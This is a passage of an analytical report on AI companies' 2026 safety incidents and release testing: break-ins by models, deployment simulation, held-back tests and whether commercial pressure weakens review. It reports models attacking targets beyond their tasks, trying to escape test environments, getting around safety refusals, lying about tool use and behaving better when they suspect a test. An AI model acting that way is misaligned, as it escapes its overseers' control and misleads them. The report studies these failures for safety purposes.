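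Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. It added new tests, including a security exercise that a model can solve only by going beyond its permitted targets. In a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%. The improvement is substantial, but 30% is still a high rate for a model with access to real systems. Unless Anthropic publishes a pass mark, outsiders cannot know whether such a result would stop a release.

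### Anthropic's measures of October and November

The false murder tip exposed a weakness in this response, which had focused on cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

There is a good case for this blunt measure, because it works immediately and doesn't require anyone to predict which evaluation will go wrong next. But it makes the tests less realistic. A model that behaves well with stored copies of web pages may behave differently on live ones, so a fault that a live test would have revealed could later reach users. Anthropic had acknowledged in July that developers must weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

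On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the release pause, the training delay and the 14-day wait described earlier. The pause lasts until Anthropic improves the filters that block misuse. The delay is at least six weeks and moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic may use it for safety and security research, but not for research on making future models more capable.

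Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing models stay available. Users therefore lose only earlier access to better models. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that holding models back had caused "costly delays".

Anthropic is using the extra time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve its models' behaviour. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

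Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, and that it released its latest product, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The pause on general release therefore began, or at least became public, after that product had reached customers.

### Whether the measures fit the harm

Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the pretraining delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard, so it would be unfair to judge the delay as a remedy for the break-ins. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The pause on general release targets misuse by outsiders, and no outsider misused the models in Anthropic's four incidents. The measures that address those incidents directly are sealed test environments, clear instructions, monitoring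 that can stop a run, and the suspension of live internet access.

A delay can also slow the arrival of dangerous AI, but the six weeks appear to do very little of this. Lifland reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, mainly because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime.

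Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can erase a large part of one company's lead over a rival and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

The estimate also doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. If 100 people work on safety and security for six weeks, that is about 12 person-years. If that work prevents the theft of the next model's weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive as soon as they would have without it. Anthropic could have moved the staff without delaying training, but the new model would then have existed before its protections were ready. To judge whether six weeks is long enough, outsiders would need to know which protections Anthropic requires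 before training starts, and whether it would wait longer if they were not in place by January.

The 14-day wait would slow progress more, if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they are not independent evidence.

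Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promised 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous stage, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei himself describes the 14 days as a first small step, and he wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period could also give Anthropic time to catch faults before a model helps build its successor. For that purpose, Anthropic should compare the length of the wait with the time it takes to find a fault. It took 72 days to find the false murder tip, about three months or more to find the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July, and at least six months to find the January break-in. A 14-day wait would have ended before it found any of these problems. Two weeks would be long enough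 if Anthropic searched every record of a new model's activity during that time, which is practical for a company that has already searched 481 million such records.

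## Using deployment evidence to test the next model

A developer that finds a failure in its records can fix the current model, but the next one may fail in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore turn failures found during deployment into tests that they run on later models before release. Such a test is useful only if the models that pass it also behave better with real users.

### From a failure to a release test

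Turning a failure into a test takes five steps.

1. Staff collect records of the failure and of similar situations in which the model behaved well. If the test contained only requests that a model should refuse, a model could pass by refusing everything.
2. They reconstruct the situation. The cheapest way is to replay a record up to the moment before the failure and let the new model continue. Anthropic did this with its 2026 break-ins, but it warns that a single step taken from the middle of another model's attack is not a reliable guide. It therefore also built simulations that the new model goes through from the beginning.
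3. They write the pass condition, including the settings. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, a model fails if it mounts a substantial attack on a planted target outside its assigned task. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it gave the failure rate of the older GPT-5.6 Sol as 48%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort.
4. They check whether passing predicts better behaviour in use, by comparing test results with what the model does after release.
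5. They decide whether the test blocks release. OpenAI now has blocking tests of this kind that Astra models must pass before internal use. A test that has not yet predicted anything may be better as a warning that prompts a closer look.

A test also needs at least one model that fails it. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Without that result, the eight passes might only have meant that the test was too easy.

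### How Deployment Simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues try to directly forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which tests built from difficult prompts do not show.

The OpenAI researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Language models with fixed instructions then count instances of the known kinds, and these rates are the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and measure how close the forecast was.

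The forecasts were based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations had identifying details removed and came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The dataset excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

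For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their first forecasts before the release in March, then improved the method and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published figures come from the second set. Nobody could have adjusted these forecasts to fit the results, but they were not available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

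### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied, though some errors were much larger. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
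| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The first forecast would have been very valuable, because it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It predicted a large improvement, but the problem became three times as common.

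Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not detect a change. Without those three cases, the simulation still did better, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the prompts in 16.

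The second method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

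Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When the researchers removed those differences from the calculation, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because OpenAI can fix many of those differences through engineering, whereas it has less control over how people's use changes after a release.

### A failure nobody had listed

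Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour made up most of the model's deception after release. OpenAI reported in a December 2025 post that its researchers had traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed the problem before release, even though the conversations used in the simulation came from GPT-5, which did not have it. This result is the best argument for replaying ordinary conversations, because developers don't write tests for failures they haven't imagined. But it covers only one fairly common failure, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

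The GPT-5.4 audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. They assumed that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, a strong assumption for an automated search.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. To measure how often GPT-5.2's work looked like it came from a test, the researchers had a separate copy of the model classify records of that work. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

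Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the harm the company wants to forecast. OpenAI instead uses another model to simulate the results of the agent's actions, giving it access to the original record and a copy of the code. A judge shown a real and a simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

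Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it with this version, using 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model's did, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down, so the method's advantage over conventional tests may shrink as models improve.

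Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better of two models 64% of the time. An auditor could use such forecasts to decide what to investigate, but they would be weak evidence for approving a release.

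### Using a forecast in a release decision

Suppose a company will not release a model that encourages emotional reliance in more than 25 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation forecasts 20. The median error is a factor of 1.5, which means half of all forecasts are within that factor of the true rate, so there is about an even chance that the real rate is between 13.3 and 30.

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are as often too high as too low, the model has about a 36% chance of exceeding the limit. The company would need a forecast of about 9 or less to be 95% sure of staying below 25.

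OpenAI's forecast for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4 was 10.6. A company that compared this directly with a limit of 25 would have released the model and then found a rate of 32.1. The stricter cut-off of 9 would have prevented the release. That margin may still be too small for some behaviours. Under the bell curve, an error as large as 21 should occur less than once in a million forecasts, but the researchers found one among 60.

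OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 replayed replies, a behaviour with that frequency would appear once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would not appear at all. Even if the simulation were perfectly realistic, the company would need about 23 cases to estimate a rate to within a factor of 1.5 with 95% confidence. With 200,000 replies, only behaviours more common than about 1 in 8,500 would produce that many.

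Behaviours below the floor can still affect many people. On a service that writes 2 billion replies a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 replies occurs 10,000 times a day. OpenAI can lower the floor by replaying more conversations, or by choosing risky ones and correcting for that choice, as in the monitoring method described earlier. For the rarest and most severe failures, it still relies on targeted tests and on people who try to make the model misbehave.

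### Why the simulation misses slow harm

Deployment Simulation has the new model generate a new version of one reply in a past conversation and leaves the rest unchanged. The user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, and no user answers the new reply, so the method cannot show whether the new model would gradually lead someone to withdraw from friends, return to it more often or believe something false.

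Suppose a warmer model leads people to use it 5% more each month. The simulation would forecast no change, but after a year people would use the model 1.8 times as much and receive 1.8 times as many harmful replies, even if the rate per reply stayed the same.

Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. But they were trying to forecast the rate of bad replies, so longer simulations might still be useful for studying effects on people.

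The simulation can still detect replies that might contribute to a slow harm, but its forecasts of how often they will occur have not been reliable. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low by a factor of 3 for encouraging emotional reliance and by a factor of 1.7 for reinforcing delusions or mania. Even if the forecasts were perfect, only a follow-up study could show how many people such replies eventually harm.

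### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's 2026 experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods shows how internal use can improve tests. The company paused internal use after failures that its tests had missed, then restored limited access with new tests and safeguards. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. It could also reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

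OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is the most important check on any test built from an incident, but the company gave no figures. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it trained the model to remember them better, which addresses a cause that could produce many different failures.

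When OpenAI replayed the old situations to test its safeguards, the model did not always misbehave again, partly because its output varies from run to run. One replay without misbehavior is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a model misbehaves in 30% of replays, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while the chance that ten replays all miss it is about 3%.

OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account on 20 July. The next day it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a different internal research model. Good behaviour during staff use gave little protection against a failure during security tests.

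### Training to the last incident

A company can make a model pass a test based on a past incident by teaching it to respect limits in general or to recognise situations that resemble the incident. The score may be the same either way, but only the first method protects against incidents unlike the original. Anthropic acknowledges that future incidents may involve different behaviours and causes.

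Two of Anthropic's simulations show that results on one test can reveal little about results on another. One is the security exercise described in the previous section. In the other, a model could finish an ordinary coding task only by probing or breaking out of its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted escape in the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
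| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A company that used only the coding task would conclude that Mythos 5.1 had stopped breaking rules, even though it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. The exact rates are uncertain because another model runs the simulations and tries to provoke misbehaviour.

Astra's perfect score on a test based on one company's incident was not enough to predict its behaviour in a related scenario. It never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested it on a scenario based on cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected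 that the scenario was a simulation, so it might have been more careful with real systems.

There is also evidence that Astra improved more broadly. OpenAI says that it did not build training tasks to imitate its Hugging Face test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. It also wrote two tests after Astra's training had finished. In one, a safety system had just refused permission for an action, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs while Astra never did. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an access error, and the failure rate fell from 64% for Sol to 19% for Astra. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on these tests, so some of what it learned must carry over to new situations, although the 19% failure rate shows that the learning is incomplete.

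### Held-back cases

The usual protection against overfitting is to keep some cases out of training and use them only for testing. A company should hold back whole incidents instead of scattered conversations from each one, because conversations from the same incident may be nearly identical. OpenAI does something similar in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacking program that it did not use to generate training data.

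Held-back cases lose their value if a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose every version of a model has a true failure rate of 10%, and the company will release one that fails at most 5 of 100 held-back cases. Each version has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. The company should therefore limit how often staff can run the held-back test, or let an outside body keep the cases and report only the result. Drawing new conversations from recent use for each release also helps, because nobody can train a model on a sample before it is drawn.

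Anthropic's newer models improved on a test without being tuned to it. After the break-ins, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to measure whether models explain away evidence that their actions are harmful or forbidden. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged below 2. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely during training, so the newer models probably improved for more general reasons.

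### Simulated long relationships

To test for harms that develop slowly, a company could use another model to simulate the user. OpenAI does this for Astra in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a difficult simulated user who responds to what Astra writes. OpenAI checks every reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests check only the last one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. These tests can reveal a model that responds well at first but gives in after an hour of pressure, though they don't cover a relationship that develops over months.

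A longer version could give each simulated user a job, friends, worries and a memory of earlier conversations. Four conversations a week for six months, with 20 replies in each, would produce 2,080 replies per user, or about 2 million for a thousand users. That is more than the number of conversations in OpenAI's study. The company could measure whether the model increasingly discourages contact with friends, and whether it responds differently once the user has come to depend on it.

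Nobody knows whether simulated users become dependent in the way people do. The model playing the user may give up a false belief too easily, or act out a decline because its instructions call for one. To check this, a company could run the simulation on two older models whose real users it has already followed for a year, and see whether the model that did more harm to those users also does more harm in the simulation. Until a simulation passes that check, the company should not use a good result to shorten a staged release or replace a follow-up study, though a bad result would still be a reason to investigate before release.

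## Checking whether safety review weakens during commercial success

A better test protects nobody if reviewers approve releases despite bad results. Many critics think AI companies' reviews weaken as their products sell, and they usually treat three causes as one: success makes reviewers overconfident, competition rewards the company that releases first, and growth brings more releases than the staff can examine properly. It helps to separate these causes because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

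### Confidence from past success

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the first cause in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets as early as the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so engineers analysed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk. After more flights returned safely with damaged seals, the engineers came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers mostly followed NASA's rules, so checking for rule violations would not have revealed the problem.

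Rapid growth makes this mistake easier for an AI company to make. Suppose a reviewer tolerates 1 serious harm per 100,000 users, while the true rate is 2. If the number of users doubles every 8 months and the harm takes 12 months to surface, the growth formula given earlier puts the observed rate at only about 0.7, so the model seems to meet the release standard. Without anyone breaking the rules, the reviewer might then accept a successor that does 40% more harm, because its observed rate would be 0.99. Its true rate would be 2.8, almost three times the limit.

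| Users double every | Observed harms per 100,000 users, if the true rate is 2 | Seems to meet a limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.25 | Yes |
| 8 months | 0.71 | Yes |
| 12 months | 1.00 | Just |
| 24 months | 1.41 | No |
| No growth | 2.00 | No |

If growth stopped suddenly after doubling every eight months, the observed rate would pass the limit four months later and reach 2 after a year. The reviewer's record therefore looks best when the business is growing fastest, even if the reviewer is honest and careful.

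### The prize for releasing first

The second cause needs no overconfidence. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models a race between two companies that know exactly how harmful their models are. Each model gets better and less harmful the longer its developer works on it, but the first company to release takes a share α of the market, which is more than half. A company that expects its rival to release tomorrow gains by releasing today. The rival reasons the same way, so the date moves forward until going first is worth no more than coming second at the best possible time:

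e^(−rt) × q(t) × α = e^(−rT) × q(T) × (1 − α)

Here t is the date of the first release, T is the date a company without rivals would choose, q is the model's quality at a given date, and r is the rate at which delay reduces profits.

In Qi's worked case, quality rises from 0 towards 1, and harm is the square of the remaining gap. The table adds two invented rates, with the gap closing at 15% a month and delay eroding profits at 3% a month.

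| Market share of the first to release | First release, in months | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 11.9 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

If the first company to release gets 60% of the market instead of half, the first release comes about eight months sooner and does roughly 11 times as much harm. Qi has both companies release on that early date, but with these payoffs, a company whose rival has just released does better by waiting until month 12, so the race may cause only the first release to come too early.

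Another assumption in the model is that extra time makes an AI system safer. But a company could spend that time making the system more capable instead, and even long laboratory tests would miss harms that develop slowly.

There are signs that AI developers are racing each other. Qi cites the internal "Code Red" that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. Earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 wrote that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). They believe no rival would act as responsibly, so moving fast seems to them like a way to improve safety.

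### More releases than the staff can review

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) offers a theory that fits the third cause. People at work have to stay within limits on cost, workload and danger. Managers constantly press for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the limit on danger, which people often notice only when something goes wrong. Several layers of protection usually stand between a mistake and an accident, so someone who skips one check sees no bad result and does not know that a colleague has skipped another.

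Suppose a company has 20 reviewers and makes 5 major releases a year, which allows four person-years of review for each. A year later it has 30 reviewers and makes 15 releases. The company can truthfully advertise that its safety team has grown by half, but each release now gets only two person-years of review.

Review delays grow faster than the workload. Under standard queueing theory, if reviews arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a review, where u is the share of the team's time in use. A new release therefore waits an average of four review-lengths when the team is busy 80% of the time, and 19 when it is busy 95% of the time. Product managers will press for shorter reviews well before the team has run out of hours.

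### Signs an outsider can check

Outsiders rarely see a review, but they can look for traces of it. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer days of testing | System cards, testers' accounts | Automated tests are faster, or the update is small |
| Safety report published after release | Dates of the report and the launch | The first release went to few users |
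| Loosened commitments | Successive versions of a safety framework | The old promise was unworkable |
| Overruled objections | Company reports, former staff, court documents | Someone objects to almost every release |
| Fewer safety staff per release | Company statements, press reports | Better tools let each person do more |

None of these signs identifies a cause by itself. A short testing period could result from confidence, competition or a lack of staff, so the company's stated reasons and the timing matter too.

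### Testing time

The best-known allegation, reported by the *Washington Post* in July 2024, is that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. According to an apparent reprint in the Sun Journal, staff had complained about this but expected the model to pass. An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, said the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

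OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Both accounts can be true, because the allegation concerns the tests under OpenAI's safety framework, and the outside testing was separate. The outside testing began about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May, but the part done after that date could not have informed the decision to launch.

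In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers got six months for that model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible for some tests, since a company can replay a million conversations in days, but less convincing for tests that depend on a person thinking of a new way to misuse the model.

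Two accounts from one company do not establish a trend, especially because testing time is hard to define. A tester may receive an early version months before release and the final one the day before. The number of days between the final version and the release decision would be useful, but system cards do not usually include it.

### Late safety reports

The date of a safety report is easier to check. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after OpenAI launched the model. In late March 2025, Google publicly released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental. It published the model card, a shorter safety report, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

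A company may finish its tests long before anyone writes them up, so a late report does not prove that it skipped them. But a late report prevents outsiders from objecting before people start using the model. Labels such as "experimental" also weaken the rule if a company can apply them to a model that millions of people use.

### Loosened commitments

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than that developer.

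The conditions matter, but the clause makes OpenAI's release standard depend partly on its least careful competitor. If every company had such a clause and stayed only slightly stricter than the laxest one, a single bad release could lower all their standards. OpenAI can defend the clause by arguing that its safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. That argument is more convincing for help with weapons, where an attacker needs only one unsafe model, than for emotional dependence, where each company's restraint protects its own users.

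Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed language implying that it would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. It said it made the change partly because its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed quick tests for biological knowledge, but nobody could show that they were truly dangerous. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that a unilateral pause "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

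In a blog post giving their own views, writers at the research centre GovAI said they first reacted negatively to the change but became more positive after studying it. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. But the old promise had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports.

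The change is good evidence that competition can loosen a commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's reviews became less careful. A company can review a model thoroughly, publish an alarming conclusion and release the model anyway, and the new policy makes it easier to do so within the rules.

A dispute over another OpenAI model shows how a commitment can weaken without any change to its text. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model could not act independently over long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also said that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. Such uncertain evidence leaves whoever interprets the framework a lot of room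 to choose the convenient reading.

### Scored studies of promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept eight promises from 2023, using 30 yes-or-no questions and the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

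A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company might have kept its promise without publishing proof. Companies have good reasons not to publish security details. The study also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether any company was getting worse. Its highest scorers included the most commercially successful AI developers. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that success makes companies careless, though large companies also have more resources to publish evidence.

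In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore depend on the reviewers' standards, but anyone can check how the pledges changed by comparing published versions.

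### Objections from staff

In the clearest documented case of a company overruling its reviewers, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users, even though some testers were uneasy about it. Confidence in good test results explains the decision better than haste does. Other evidence comes from former employees, such as Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research. He resigned days after GPT-4o's original launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

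In November 2026 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* adds that several employees feared their executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

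These accounts show that some insiders expect the reviews to fail under pressure. They include no example of a release that went ahead over a reviewer's objection, and the models involved had not yet been released. Worried staff may also be more willing than others to talk to journalists.

State governments make a similar accusation in court. California blames the Hugging Face break-in on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says OpenAI traded users' safety for market value, as its valuation rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in under four years. No court has tested California's allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes. OpenAI replied that every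 major laboratory has found the same problem. If so, OpenAI's culture is a poor explanation for it, though competition among the laboratories could still explain it.

### The pauses of 2026 and revenue

The pauses and withheld models of 2026 are the main evidence against the view that safety review weakens during commercial success. A company whose review had collapsed would be unlikely to have stopped its own training or held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In August it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan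 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Comparing the dates with revenue gives a less clear picture. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already tripled between March and July 2025, from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The 2026 figures below come from the company's securities filing of 2 November, with the first two quarters calculated from the growth rates.

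| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Decisions affecting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | – | Drops the pause commitment, starts holding back Mythos |
| Second | About $11.6 billion | 144% | Continues to hold back Mythos until June |
| Third | $17 billion | 47% | Stops cybersecurity tests, pauses some training |
| Fourth | Not yet published | – | Pauses general release of new frontier models, delays pretraining |

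OpenAI's growth was slowing too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Most of the pauses came when growth was slowing, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do at the height of a boom. They also followed break-ins that had become public or soon would. Organisations often become strict after an accident. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost Columbia after years of treating damage from falling foam as routine. A company may therefore pause after an incident even if its review had weakened beforehand and will weaken again.

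The slowdown also does not prove that commercial success had been the problem. At 47% growth a quarter, revenue still doubles in under six months, and the July break-ins are enough to explain most of what the companies did next.

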